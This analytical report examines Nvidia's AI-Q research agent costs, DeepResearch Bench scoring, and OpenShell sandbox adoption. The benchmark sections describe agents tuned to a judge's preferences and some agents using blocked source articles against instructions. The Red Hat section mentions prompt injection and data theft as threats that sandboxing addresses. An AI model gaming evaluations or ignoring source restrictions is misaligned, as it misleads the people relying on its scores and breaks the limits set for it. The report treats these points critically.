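If both kinds of work have the same mix of input and output, the table follows a simple rule:

```
saving = research share × (1 − Nemotron price / GPT-5.2 price)
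```

For that mix, Nemotron costs an average of 14 cents per million tokens and the other model costs $2.98. Because Nemotron costs so little, the percentage saved is almost equal to research's share of the tokens, and the saving passes 50% when that share is just over 52%.

Other pricing assumptions reduce the saving without changing the conclusion. Searches cost the same whichever model reads the results, so adding 30 cents to both totals lowers the saving from 76% to 69%. Paying the median price for Nemotron instead of DeepInfra's lowers it from 76% to 71%. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, meaning text it has recently processed. This discount helps the all-GPT version more, because agents resend much of the same context with every call. If 80% of GPT-5.2's input were cached, the hybrid would still save 74% before search costs.

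Nemotron might also need more tokens than GPT-5.2 to do the same research. In this example, it would have to use about eight times as many before the saving fell below 50%.

A saving of more than half is therefore credible for research-heavy questions, provided that the alternative is a frontier model for every step. But running everything on Nemotron would cost 14 cents before searches, a fifth of the hybrid's price, and Nvidia's default configuration for testing AI-Q on DeepResearch Bench uses Nemotron for the agent. A company that chooses the hybrid over that set-up pays extra for better orchestration and needs to know how much the reports improve, which the formula doesn't measure.

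### Running the model on one's own hardware

A company that runs Nemotron itself pays for the hardware by the hour, whether or not anyone is asking questions. The sample configuration in Nvidia's *Deployment Guide for Nemotron v3 Super on TensorRT LLM* spreads the model over four graphics processors. *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16*, the cloud company Vultr's instructions for running the full-precision version, uses eight.

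Assume that each processor costs $3 an hour, including power and maintenance. Four of them then cost $288 a day. The number of questions that would justify this depends on what the company would otherwise pay for the research part of each question:

| Alternative for the research | Cost per question | Questions per day to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron from DeepInfra | $0.11 | About 2,570 |
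| Nemotron at the median price | $0.28 | About 1,040 |
| GPT-5.2 | $2.38 | About 120 |

With eight processors, the company would need twice as many questions. Few companies ask thousands of deep research questions a day, so most would save more by renting Nemotron from a host. Those that run it themselves will more often do so to keep confidential documents on their own machines.

The calculation also assumes that four processors can handle the load. At 2,570 questions a day, they would have to process an average of about 24,000 tokens a second over 24 hours, and more during working hours, when demand peaks.

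The toolkit's sizing calculator runs simulated users at the same time and measures how response times change. Nvidia's *How to Scale Your LangGraph Agents in Production* describes how the company prepared an earlier version of AI-Q for its own staff. The profiler showed that calls to an older Nemotron model were the main bottleneck, so the team knew which part to expand. The team then tested 10 to 50 simultaneous users to estimate the hardware needed for 200. The team also found a service with too few processor cores and several places where a slow model call made the application fail.

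In the post's simplified example, one graphics processor supports ten users, so a hundred users need ten processors. This is a reasonable first estimate, but searches and databases can also slow down under load, and adding graphics processors does not fix that.

### Later tests of mixed models

Nvidia published better evidence that combining models can cut costs in August, when it released NeMo Switchyard, software that chooses a model for each request or step of an agent's work. *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* (Patience, 2026) reports that in an internal benchmark, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for everything cost about $180. Adding a small Nemotron model cut the cost by 47%, to about $95, with almost no change in the number of tasks completed. Adding two more open models lowered it to about $72.

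Nvidia advertised the result as "nearly one-third of Opus 4.8 alone", although $72 is 40% of $180. Patience objects to the baseline too, because no cost-sensitive team would use the most expensive model for every step. The same objection applies to the March claim if Nvidia used a similar baseline.

Nvidia's *Route AI Agent Workloads Across Models with NVIDIA NeMo Switchyard* summarises tests by other companies, which produced very different savings. LangChain ran 145 agent tasks five times and sent only 7% of the calls to Opus 4.8. Costs fell by 74%, but accuracy dropped about six percentage points. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, combined Claude Opus 5 with the open model Kimi K2.7. The combination saved about 28% and scored 2.8 points lower than Opus 5 alone.

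These tests used different tasks and divided the work differently, so they do not confirm the figure for AI-Q. They do suggest that a cost claim should be reported with an accuracy figure, and that savings vary too much between jobs for one percentage to be a reliable guide.

### Did the cheaper version take first place?

Nvidia has not shown that one configuration achieved both the claimed cost reduction and AI-Q's first place, though the press release suggests this by putting them in the same sentence. The tutorial's hybrid uses the standard Nemotron 3 Super, whereas the benchmark version used the fine-tuned one. Biswas and colleagues do not name the models behind the benchmark version's planner and orchestrator, so it is unclear whether that version was a hybrid.

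They also list the ensemble of parallel pipelines and the refiner among the ingredients "central to the result". With three pipelines, the hybrid in the example above would cost $3.03 including searches, compared with $3.28 for a single pipeline that uses only GPT-5.2. The saving would shrink from 69% to less than 8%, not counting the cost of merging and refining the reports, and with four pipelines the hybrid would be more expensive.

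The benchmark version could still be much cheaper than an equally elaborate ensemble of frontier models. Nvidia had already made the refiner's reference reports with frontier models alone, so it was well placed to compare the costs, but it has published neither the cost of those runs nor their scores. Developers who install the tutorial's hybrid can expect to pay less than they would using a frontier model throughout, but there is no published score for the reports it writes.

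## What AI-Q's first place on DeepResearch Bench shows

AI-Q led two public rankings of research agents in March 2026, scoring 55.95 on DeepResearch Bench and 54.50 on DeepResearch Bench II. DeepResearch Bench uses a language model to rate report quality, and AI-Q's lead there was small and brief. DeepResearch Bench II uses a model to check each report for specific findings that human experts have published. AI-Q scored about nine points higher on it than the best commercial agent in the benchmark's original paper, which is better evidence that AI-Q finds the right information than its DeepResearch Bench result.

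### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

*DeepResearch Bench* contains 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. To get a realistic mix of topics, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that needed several rounds of searching and analysis, and the topics of these questions determined how many tasks each of 22 fields received. PhDs and practitioners with more than five years' experience then proposed the tasks.

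Such tasks have no single right answer, so Du and colleagues score the reports with a method they call RACE. Another language model, the judge, does most of the work:

1. The judge decides how much comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability should each count for the task. It does this several times, and the benchmark averages the weights.
2. The judge writes detailed criteria for each of these qualities.
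3. The judge reads the agent's report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. The benchmark's software combines the scores into one total for each report and compares the totals:

```
RACE score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total)
```

The rankings show this number multiplied by 100. Du and colleagues added the reference report because the judge tended to give every report high marks when it scored them one at a time. They took the reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

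### What 55.95 means

A score of 50 means that the judge rated the agent's report and the reference equally, as *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on agents that use the web, explains. At 55.95, the agent's total is about 27% higher than the reference's, because 55.95 divided by 44.05 is 1.27. Here is an invented example for one task:

| Quality | Weight | AI-Q's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
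| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Insight | 35% | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Instruction following | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Readability | 15% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Weighted total | | 8.910 | 7.015 |

The score is 100 × 8.910 / (8.910 + 7.015), or 55.95. The benchmark calculates this ratio for each of the 100 tasks and averages the results, so AI-Q's typical advantage is only roughly 27%.

The formula also compresses the best agents' scores into a narrow range. If AI-Q's report in the example had earned a perfect ten for every quality, it would still have scored only 58.8, so a one-point gap near the top is larger than it looks. AI-Q's score of 55.95 means that the judge preferred its reports to those of a commercial agent from eleven months earlier, not that AI-Q got 55.95% of anything right.

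### Why RACE does not measure accuracy

In its March press release, Nvidia called both rankings "accuracy" leaderboards. That word is wrong for DeepResearch Bench, because the judge receives the task, the two reports and the criteria, but not the sources, and the software removes citation formatting from the reports before the judge reads them. If AI-Q gave a wrong but plausible figure for renewable energy jobs in Germany, the judge would probably not notice, and might reward the report for being specific. Nvidia is more careful in its own documentation, *Benchmarks*, where it labels this test "Report quality" and lists a different test, FreshQA, for factual accuracy.

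Du and colleagues evaluate citations with a separate method called FACT. A model extracts each statement that has a citation and merges duplicates. The software then fetches the cited page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT calculates the percentage of citations that support their statements and the average number of supported statements per task.

The original results show how little RACE reveals about citations:

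| System | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 77.96% | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.48 | 94.04% | 9.78 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most reliable citations but the lowest RACE score of any system in the paper. Its reports had few supported statements, so the judge was probably right to rate them as thin. But a reader choosing an agent by RACE score alone would have picked one with nearly a fifth of its citations unsupported.

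Nvidia published no FACT results for AI-Q with its announcement. The benchmark's submission rules recommend the FACT file but don't require it. AI-Q's own citation check is no substitute for FACT results, because it covers only the source addresses.

FutureSearch, a company that tests research agents, runs a benchmark that comes closer to measuring accuracy. Its *Deep Research Bench* has 91 tasks with carefully worked-out answers, and agents search a stored copy of the web that does not change. A score on this benchmark does not show how an agent would do on Du and colleagues' test, which has almost the same name and which Nvidia's documentation also writes as "Deep Research Bench".

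### How DeepResearch Bench II works

Much of the same team built the second version, *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), to correct weaknesses in tests like their own. They objected that language models had written the criteria in many earlier benchmarks, which could bias the scores. They also pointed out that a citation check can't catch a false claim if the source is wrong.

They started with 132 review articles and reports by experts, and turned each into a research task on the same subject. They then built a list of facts and conclusions that a good answer should contain:

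1. A language model drafted the task and its criteria from the expert's article.
2. The team tested the criteria on the article itself. If it met fewer than 90% of those on information or analysis, the model had probably made some up, so it started again.
3. Human annotators removed redundant or illogical criteria and clarified the wording.
4. Experts in each field spent more than 400 hours in total reviewing and refining the result.

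This produced 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 71 per task, compared with 10 to 25 in the original benchmark. Each criterion includes the expected answer. For example, to pass one criterion, a report on small cities has to state that a mismatch in job structure causes the loss of workers, not just give some reasons why they leave. The judge can compare the report with the criterion without knowing anything about labour markets.

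The criteria cover information recall, analysis and presentation. Each task's score is the share of its criteria that the report meets, and the benchmark score is the average across tasks. AI-Q scored 54.50, so its reports met a little over half of the criteria on average, or about 39 out of 71.

Calling this an accuracy score is more reasonable, because a report must contain the right fact to meet a criterion, but it mainly measures coverage. The 45.5% that AI-Q missed may include both facts it left out and facts it got wrong, which are different problems for a reader. A report could also get full marks while containing ten false statements that no criterion covers.

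The expert articles are on the open web, so an agent might find one and copy its conclusions. The benchmark therefore gives agents a list of articles they may not use. According to the README of *DeepResearch Bench II*, the judge gives no credit for a finding if the report cites a blocked article to support it. This rule misses reports that use a blocked article without citing it. Li and colleagues found that some agents used blocked articles despite the instruction, and strongly recommended that developers block them in the search tool. AI-Q's developers control its search tools and could have done this, but Biswas and colleagues do not say whether they did.

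### AI-Q's margins in March 2026

Biswas and colleagues announced both scores on 12 March without naming the runners-up, but later entries on DeepResearch Bench indicate how far AI-Q led there. According to the April README of *DeepResearch Bench*, a proprietary agent called Cellcog Max took first place on 20 March with 56.13, and its sister product Cellcog entered in third with 55.31. AI-Q's 55.95 falls between them. If 55.31 was enough for third place, no older entry except AI-Q had scored higher, so AI-Q had led by at least 0.64 points. Cellcog Max then beat it by 0.18, four days after Nvidia launched the Agent Toolkit.

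AI-Q's lead on DeepResearch Bench II is less certain but probably much larger. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 45.40, the highest of the eight agents in Li and colleagues' paper, and Google's agent with Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.60. AI-Q scored 9.1 points higher than OpenAI's agent, which means it met six or seven more criteria per task. However, Li and colleagues tested agents available in November 2025, and another developer may have submitted a better one before March.

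OpenAI's agent met 89% of the presentation criteria in that paper but only 40% of those on information recall. Agents already wrote well-organised reports, so a score in the fifties almost certainly requires finding more of the evidence. Separate scores for the three groups of criteria would have confirmed this, but Biswas and colleagues did not give them.

AI-Q had also improved a great deal since its first appearance. In August 2025, *Measuring Open-Source Llama Nemotron Models on DeepResearch Bench* (Austin, Biswas and Titericz, 2025) reported that AI-Q had scored 40.52 using a Llama model from Meta and an older Nemotron model. Nvidia advertised that version as first in the "LLM with Search" category, which excluded dedicated research agents such as Gemini's. In their paper, Du and colleagues had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet a slightly higher score in the same category, 40.67, although they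 updated their scoring in July.

Under the formula, AI-Q's total rose from about 68% of the reference report's total to about 127% in seven months. Nvidia replaced both the models and the workflow during that time, so the increase does not show which change helped most.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Du and colleagues tested whether RACE reflects human opinion by recruiting more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For 50 of the Chinese tasks, three of these experts scored reports by four agents. When the experts preferred one report to another, RACE matched their preference 71.33% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 68.44% of the time. Scores from a simple prompt asking the model to rate each report matched the experts' preferences only 58.89% of the time, so the criteria and the reference improve the judgement.

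This is good evidence that RACE can separate a strong agent from a weak one. The average scores of the four agents also followed the human averages almost perfectly, although a close match is easy to get with only four points. The evidence that RACE can reliably rank agents separated by only 0.64 points, AI-Q's lead, is much weaker. The experts did not rate any reports on the English tasks, and the test probably used the paper's four commercial agents, whose scores range from about 40 to 49. Nobody has shown that people would prefer AI-Q's reports to those of a system less than a point behind it.

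A gap of 0.18 could also be due to chance. If an agent's scores on individual tasks typically differed from its average by four points, its average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.4, and a different but equally fair set of tasks could easily reverse the gap. The same applies to Cellcog Max's lead over AI-Q, so the two are best treated as tied.

For DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues had people check ten reports against the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts matched the human annotators' on 91.75% of the criteria, though ten reports is a small sample. Errors on one criterion in twelve would matter less here, because some give undeserved credit and others take away deserved credit. A nine-point gap is unlikely to come from such errors alone, unless the judge consistently favours one agent's style.

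### What happened when the judge changed

In spring 2026, Google announced that it would deprecate Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, so *DeepResearch Bench* needed a new judge. Its later README gives the rates at which three candidate models agreed with human preferences on the 200 reports that people had already rated: 73% for GPT-5.5, 71.33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% for Claude Opus 4.7. *DeepResearch Bench* chose GPT-5.5 on 11 May and started a separate ranking for it.

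A few agents were scored by both judges, and their results show that the two sets of scores are not comparable. The GPT-5.5 scores come from *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which reproduces the official rankings as of 14 September. Meituan is a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench, Gemini judge | DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.5 judge | DeepResearch Bench II, Gemini judge | DeepResearch Bench II, GPT-5.5 judge |
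|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 47.84 | 45.40 | 43.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.98 | 41.98 | 39.98 |
| Perplexity Research | 42.25 | 43.05 | 38.58 | 33.65 |
| Cellcog Max | 56.67 | 55.78 | Not listed | Not listed |

The older agents kept their order on both tests, which is reassuring. But on DeepResearch Bench they gained about a point each, while Cellcog Max lost almost one. Cellcog Max therefore fell nearly two points relative to them, three times AI-Q's lead in March. Cellcog's developers may have adapted their agent to the old judge's preferences or submitted different reports. The authors had also changed how they clean up long reports before scoring them.

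Scores on DeepResearch Bench II fell by two to five points, partly because the new evaluation ignores images. These drops are much smaller than AI-Q's 9.1-point lead over OpenAI's agent, so AI-Q would probably still lead the agents in the original paper under the new evaluation.

### Tuning an agent to a public test

All the tasks and criteria in both benchmarks are public. Li and colleagues released the data for DeepResearch Bench II on 24 February 2026, about two weeks before Nvidia announced its result. Scoring is also cheap. Based on the two papers' figures for Gemini, one full evaluation costs about $13 on DeepResearch Bench and $33 on DeepResearch Bench II, plus the cost of writing the reports. A developer can therefore try many versions of an agent, keep the changes that raise the score and submit the best version.

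Some of these changes would help any reader, while others only improve the judge's score. Even without changes of the second kind, a developer who picks the best of many runs benefits from luck. Biswas and colleagues do not say how many versions they scored before submitting.

The instructions for AI-Q's refiner, the optional last editing step, fit the tests well, although there is no evidence that Nvidia trained AI-Q on the test questions. The instructions call for figures and comparison tables, and one of Li and colleagues' sample criteria reads "Presented the change in gold prices in table form". A judge looking for comprehensiveness and insight would also tend to reward the extra detail, though a manager who wants a two-page answer might not.

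The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a Meituan agent that scored above 55 for comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following on DeepResearch Bench, but only 49.96 for readability, slightly worse than the reference. The LongCat team acknowledges that the agent's reports can be long, dense or repetitive. The agent's overall score of 55.25 would still have placed it third in the official ranking.

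The best protection against tuning would be to test agents on tasks that their developers cannot see in advance. A company considering AI-Q can do this on a small scale by giving several agents twenty questions from its own work and asking staff to rate the reports without knowing which agent wrote them. This would also test AI-Q on the company's internal documents, which neither benchmark covers.

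### Reproducing the scores

Biswas and colleagues say both results came from a single open and reproducible "stack". The two submissions share a design, but each has its own branch of the code, so they may have used different settings. Reproducing the results also requires the fine-tuned Nemotron model and the right number of parallel pipelines.

In the documentation for version 1.2.1 of the standard release, Nvidia tells developers how to run DeepResearch Bench. They download the 100 tasks, have AI-Q write the reports with `nat eval`, convert the output and run the benchmark's scoring program. Nvidia lists no expected score, so a developer who gets 48 cannot tell whether the installation is faulty or the standard version is weaker than the one in the ranking.

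Meituan's tests suggest how much the software around a model can matter. The LongCat team ran one of its older models on DeepResearch Bench II twice. The model scored 33.13 in a simple loop of searching and writing, and 48.68 with planners, parallel researchers and editors around it. Switching to Meituan's newest model added less than three points. AI-Q is a different system, but developers who leave out its specialists, ensemble or refiner may not get the March scores. Those scores also don't show that Nemotron is a better research model than its competitors, because they measure the whole system.

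An outside team couldn't repeat the test exactly, because the web has changed since March and language models do not give the same answer twice. But it could check whether AI-Q's score comes out near 56. The original scoring code is still public, and the old judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may still be available, since Meituan's team used it for another benchmark in its report. Nvidia deserves some credit for letting outsiders inspect AI-Q's code, which they can't do with a proprietary agent like Cellcog Max.

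### Who has led since March

First place on DeepResearch Bench changed hands several times in 2026:

| Date | Leader | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March (Nvidia's announcement) | AI-Q | 55.95 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 20 March | Cellcog Max | 56.13 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 13 April | Grep Deep Research | 56.23 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 16 April | Xiaoyi DeepResearch | 57.00 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 14 September (Meituan's copy) | ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 55.99 | GPT-5.5 |

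By mid-April, AI-Q ranked fourth at best. The three agents known to be ahead of it were proprietary, so it may still have been the best open-source entry. The closest open-source rival in the authors' announcements, MS-Agent Agentic Insight, scored 55.31.

AI-Q appears in neither official ranking from September, but this does not mean that it did badly. The new DeepResearch Bench ranking kept only the results from the original paper. Everyone else was asked to submit again, which Nvidia had apparently not done. The DeepResearch Bench II ranking uses new scores for reports that were already public and leaves out any submitted only as PDF files.

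OpenAI's o3-based agent led DeepResearch Bench II in September with 43.00, because the list contained only five agents, all from 2025. Meituan tested newer agents itself with the same judge. Its own agent scored 51.35, Claude's research agent with Opus 5 scored 48.18, and ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.16. Mercor, a recruitment and data company, also runs a ranking on a slightly smaller version of the test, with 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria. The top score there is 56.1%, but it is a poor comparison with AI-Q's 54.50 because the set of tasks is different.

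AI-Q would score roughly 49.5 to 52.5 on DeepResearch Bench II if the new judge, GPT-5.5, lowered its score by two to five points, as it did for the older agents. That would put the March version close to Meituan's agent and ahead of the commercial products that Meituan tested six months later. Nvidia could replace this estimate with a real result by having GPT-5.5 grade its March reports.

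## Who uses the toolkit and what Nvidia gains

By December 2026, Nvidia had named about twenty companies that had adopted OpenShell or were building it into products. It rarely said how far along they were, and the best-documented product, from Red Hat, is still a developer preview. Nvidia gives the software away, and OpenShell runs on ordinary computers. The company still profits if customers trust agents enough to run more of them, because agents need the processors it sells.

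### The companies named in March

Nvidia's launch announcements described companies as using, integrating or exploring the toolkit, or promised that they "will adopt" it. A company that is exploring software may never use it. The component matters too, because a company that runs a Nemotron model doesn't necessarily run OpenShell. Sorted by component, the relationships around the launch included these:

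- **Nemotron.** ServiceNow and Salesforce were already using Nemotron models in production, according to Patience and Ashley. Eight AI companies, among them Mistral AI, Perplexity and Cursor, joined a coalition to contribute data, tests and expertise to future Nemotron models.
- **AI-Q.** LangChain distributed it to developers who already used LangChain's tools.
- **OpenShell.** In its second post on the runtime, Nvidia wrote that it was collaborating with security partners including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Google. Trend Micro described its TrendAI business as "working with NVIDIA" on governance and enforcement for OpenShell.

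The companies furthest along were therefore using Nemotron, while those linked to OpenShell were mostly security firms planning to add to it. This is unsurprising, because Nvidia had only just released OpenShell. Patience and Ashley wrote that buyers would want independent security audits and working installations in regulated industries, and that there was no sign of either yet.

They also asked whether ServiceNow, Salesforce and SAP would integrate Nvidia's runtime more deeply or quietly build their own. ServiceNow had integrated OpenShell by June, using it to secure Project Arc, its autonomous agent for desktop computers, and Nvidia listed the company as an adopter in December. SAP was embedding OpenShell in Joule Studio, its software for building agents, by June. Salesforce's position is less clear. Nvidia left it out of the June announcement, but in September named Slack, which Salesforce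 owns, as a company adopting OpenShell.

TrendAI appeared again in December as one of the security companies that had run safety models on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX hardware. Nvidia's short list of OpenShell adopters, published the same day, did not include TrendAI, but the list was incomplete.

### The June integrations

On 1 June, at its GTC conference in Taipei, Nvidia named many more products. Its wording again covered very different stages:

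| Company | Stage in June | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Had secured it with OpenShell | Project Arc |
| Cadence | Using OpenShell | ChipStack AI Super Agent, which designs and verifies chips |
| Dassault Systèmes | Using NemoClaw and OpenShell to develop a product | Agents for design, simulation and manufacturing |
| Siemens | Integrating NemoClaw and OpenShell | Fuse EDA AI Agent, for designing chips and circuit boards |
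| SAP | Embedding OpenShell | Joule Studio |
| Red Hat | Integrating OpenShell | Red Hat AI |
| Canonical | "Will integrate" OpenShell | Ubuntu |
| Foxconn | Piloting NemoClaw | Nurabot and CoDoctor, for clinical work |
| CrowdStrike and Palantir | Using or integrating Nemotron | Security and data-analysis agents |

Nvidia was the first customer to use Cadence's ChipStack to verify its chip designs autonomously. This shows that Nvidia trusts the product with valuable work, but it is weaker evidence of demand from companies that have no stake in OpenShell's success.

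Microsoft and Nvidia also announced a joint project for Windows. Microsoft would add new security features to the operating system, and OpenShell would add further policy controls. Nvidia promised that OpenShell would send some queries to local models according to the user's privacy policy and disguise personal information in queries to cloud models. The routing to local models resembles the privacy router Nvidia had advertised in March, but OpenShell 0.1.x does not sort prompts this way.

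### Adoption since September

When Nvidia announced version 0.1.0 on 28 September, it named Cadence, Slack and Gecko Robotics. Blanco writes in his article's summary that all three had already adopted OpenShell, but in the text, citing Nvidia's technical blog, he writes that they "are adopting" it for specific uses in chip design, business automation and robotics. The more cautious wording is probably right, since it follows Nvidia's own account.

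On 1 December, Nvidia named ten US adopters of OpenShell. They were the software and data companies ServiceNow, IBM, Palantir and Databricks, the AI companies Perplexity, Skild AI and Nous Research, the security firm CrowdStrike, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and Rockwell Automation, which makes factory control systems. In June, Nvidia had mentioned only CrowdStrike's and Palantir's work with Nemotron. Perplexity was already a member of the Nemotron coalition in March.

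This is good evidence that interest has spread beyond security firms and makers of design software. But "adopted" could mean a trial by one team or a product that thousands of customers use. Barkley gave a larger number in November, writing that hundreds of organisations had used OpenShell, but that claim is ambiguous in the same way. To judge how well OpenShell works at scale, a buyer would need to know how many agents these organisations run in it, which version they use, and what the agents can access.

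### Red Hat's preview

Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, provides the most detail. According to *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell* (Stevens, 2026), Red Hat engineer Derek Carr said that Nvidia had contacted the company because both saw the same problem. His colleague Mrunal Patel said that early reports of prompt injections and stolen data had convinced them they needed a solution.

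The result is part of OpenShift AI 3.5, Red Hat's software for running AI models and agents. Red Hat calls the OpenShell feature a Developer Preview and plans a Tech Preview, the next stage, for version 3.6. Customers who follow Red Hat's instructions install OpenShell 0.0.85, which predates the 0.1.x series, so they probably get the older design with the supervisor inside the sandbox.

Red Hat combines OpenShell with other protections. It supplies signed container images for harnesses such as Codex and OpenClaw, so customers don't have to build and check their own. A separate program, NeMo Guardrails, examines the content of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and another, Garak, tests the agent with known attacks. The combination is sensible because OpenShell's built-in rules cannot detect when a permitted message is harmful.

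Red Hat also says that its customers in banking and telecoms have to prove to auditors that an agent could not have accessed a particular system, which they cannot do with a filter that is only usually right. They also want logs that their existing security software can read, and central rules that individual teams cannot weaken. OpenShell suits these requirements well in principle, but it is still a preview, which is a poor basis for satisfying an auditor. Red Hat names no bank or telecoms company that runs it in production.

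### Who governs the project

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts OpenShell, which it welcomed as a Sandbox project on 10 November (CNCF, 2026). "Sandbox" here is the lowest of the foundation's three levels for active projects and is unrelated to isolating agents. The foundation defines Sandbox projects as experimental and "not yet widely tested in production". The next level, Incubating, requires successful production use by a small number of users, and the highest, Graduated, is for stable and widely adopted software.

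Hosting OpenShell therefore doesn't mean that CNCF endorses its security. OpenShell joined a portfolio of 231 projects (CNCF, 2026), and the foundation can accept projects quickly. Google applied on 7 September to donate gVisor, an older program for isolating software, and the foundation accepted it three weeks later.

*Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell*, published on the CNCF blog on 1 December 2026, presents OpenShell as part of a shared foundation for AI developers. The blog regularly publishes posts by companies and project members as well as CNCF staff, so publication there does not make the article an independent assessment.

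The donation matters more for who controls OpenShell. In October, the code was in Nvidia's GitHub account, but Barkley's November announcement links to a separate account named after the project. Red Hat lists itself, Nvidia, Docker, GitHub, SAP, Google and Dell as backers, so enough large companies are involved to share in governing it.

OpenShell's independence from Nvidia will depend on the project's voting rules. For comparison, Perot and Chen (2026) promise in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* that developers from outside Google will be able to approve changes to gVisor's code, and that voting by organisation will later prevent Google from controlling decisions alone. If OpenShell adopts similar rules, Nvidia could not change the project's direction against the wishes of the other companies. Without them, Nvidia might keep most of its influence by employing the most developers.

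### Activity and outside contributions

Nvidia created OpenShell's public repository on 24 February. By 25 March, nine days after the launch, it had 3,768 stars, 371 forks (developers' own copies of the code) and 53 open issues. That is respectable for security software, but far below the 247,000 stars that OpenClaw had at the beginning of March. Stars indicate curiosity more than use, since a company can depend on OpenShell without starring the repository.

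Barkley counts "tens of thousands of contributions" by November. Even 20,000 would be more than 80 a day since the launch, too many to all be finished code changes. The total probably includes comments, reviews and bug reports, as such counts often do. Nvidia also develops OpenShell with coding agents and expects outside contributors to use them, so a high count reflects less human effort than it would in an older project.

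Barkley does not break the total down by employer. In June, Red Hat was making what Nvidia called key contributions, and outsiders have fixed bugs in the code, but the share of work done outside Nvidia is unknown. That share would be a better measure of the project's independence than the total.

### Which parts need Nvidia hardware

In March, OpenShell's README listed Docker as the only requirement. The current Nvidia product page describes a runtime for open or closed models, with any harness, on local machines, in the cloud or on networks with no internet connection. The parts that need Nvidia's hardware are mostly those that make agents faster or add a second layer of protection:

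| Part | Does it need Nvidia hardware? |
|---|---|
| OpenShell | No |
| Graphics processors inside an OpenShell sandbox | Yes, the March version required Nvidia's drivers |
| NemoClaw and AI-Q with hosted models | No, the hosting company supplies the hardware |
| Nemotron on a company's own machines | Not in principle, but Nvidia's deployment guide relies on software made for its processors |
| Skills such as cuDF and cuOpt | Yes, for the speed that Nvidia advertises |
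| Sentry | Yes, a BlueField-4 processor |

Nvidia nevertheless recommends its own machines. In the launch post, it said OpenShell scales from one developer using its DGX Spark desktop computer to a company's cluster of graphics processors. Every computer Nvidia named in June as suitable for OpenShell contained Nvidia chips, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenShell requires them.

The skills are the clearest link between free software and hardware sales. With a skill such as cuDF, an agent can process large tables using CUDA-X, Nvidia's libraries for its own processors. In June, Nvidia put its skills in the plug-in marketplace for Claude Code, so even a company that uses Anthropic's harness and model can end up with an agent that works best on Nvidia hardware. In December, Nvidia announced a server for such agents and claimed it ran CUDA-X tools up to 200 times as fast as a server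 with only conventional processors. Nvidia wrote these tools for graphics processors, so the comparison favors its server.

### An open standard or a way to sell hardware

Ashley (2026) argues in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* that OpenShell could become the standard foundation for governing agents. He compares it with Linux and Kubernetes, which he thinks succeeded because their licences let rival companies share them without negotiating, not because they were technically better. OpenShell has a similar licence. It also runs Claude Code and Codex without changes, so a company could apply one set of rules to agents from several suppliers.

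Nvidia makes much the same case. It promises a single policy layer for coding agents, research assistants and other agents on any operating system. In March it predicted that decisions in the next six to twelve months would shape how companies use agents for a long time. That explains why it would give OpenShell away, since a standard is most valuable to the company that establishes it early.

Ashley also sees a danger for Nvidia's competitors if companies standardise on OpenShell, because Nvidia would then control the boundary around agents that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. He wrote this in March. The donation to CNCF has since weakened the objection, because other companies can now take part in decisions and anyone can still copy the code and develop it separately.

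But Nvidia can profit without controlling OpenShell. Companies limit how many agents they run because they fear what the agents might do, and a runtime they trust reduces that fear. More agents mean more calls to models and more tools running at once, and Nvidia sells processors for both. A runtime that works everywhere may also help Nvidia compete with Google and Amazon, which rent out their own AI chips and want customers to use their own clouds' security features.

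Patience and Ashley expected a more direct route to sales. They wrote that Nvidia usually releases an open foundation and then adds managed services and configurations tuned to its own hardware, as it did with its earlier software platforms CUDA, Dynamo and NIM. The reference architecture Nvidia announced in October fits this pattern, since it uses Nvidia processors for the models, the agents and the independent monitor. Nvidia also filed a December post about Groq 3 LPX hardware under OpenShell on its developer blog.

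The evidence supports both readings. OpenShell is open software that competitors can use and increasingly help to govern, and it is also good marketing for Nvidia's machines. Customers would have reason to worry if important protections started to appear only on Nvidia hardware. Sentry is already limited to that hardware, although Nvidia describes it as an optional addition. If basic features such as credential protection were restricted in the same way, OpenShell would be much less useful as a common standard.

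Futurum, where Patience and Ashley work, discloses that it has advised many technology companies, including some mentioned in their notes. The comparison with Linux therefore calls for some caution, but the analysts also warn that companies relying on Nvidia's runtime alone would be "underprotected".

### Competing and complementary products

Ashley predicted that the big cloud companies would either match OpenShell within a year or leave the market to Nvidia. Google responded within eight months with Agent Compute Engine. It runs agents in a sandbox where they can't access credentials for other services, according to an October note by Vikram Rathnam and Ashley. This overlaps with one of OpenShell's main features. A company that already runs everything on Google's cloud may prefer Google's product, while OpenShell is more attractive to a company whose agents run on laptops, its own servers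 and several clouds.

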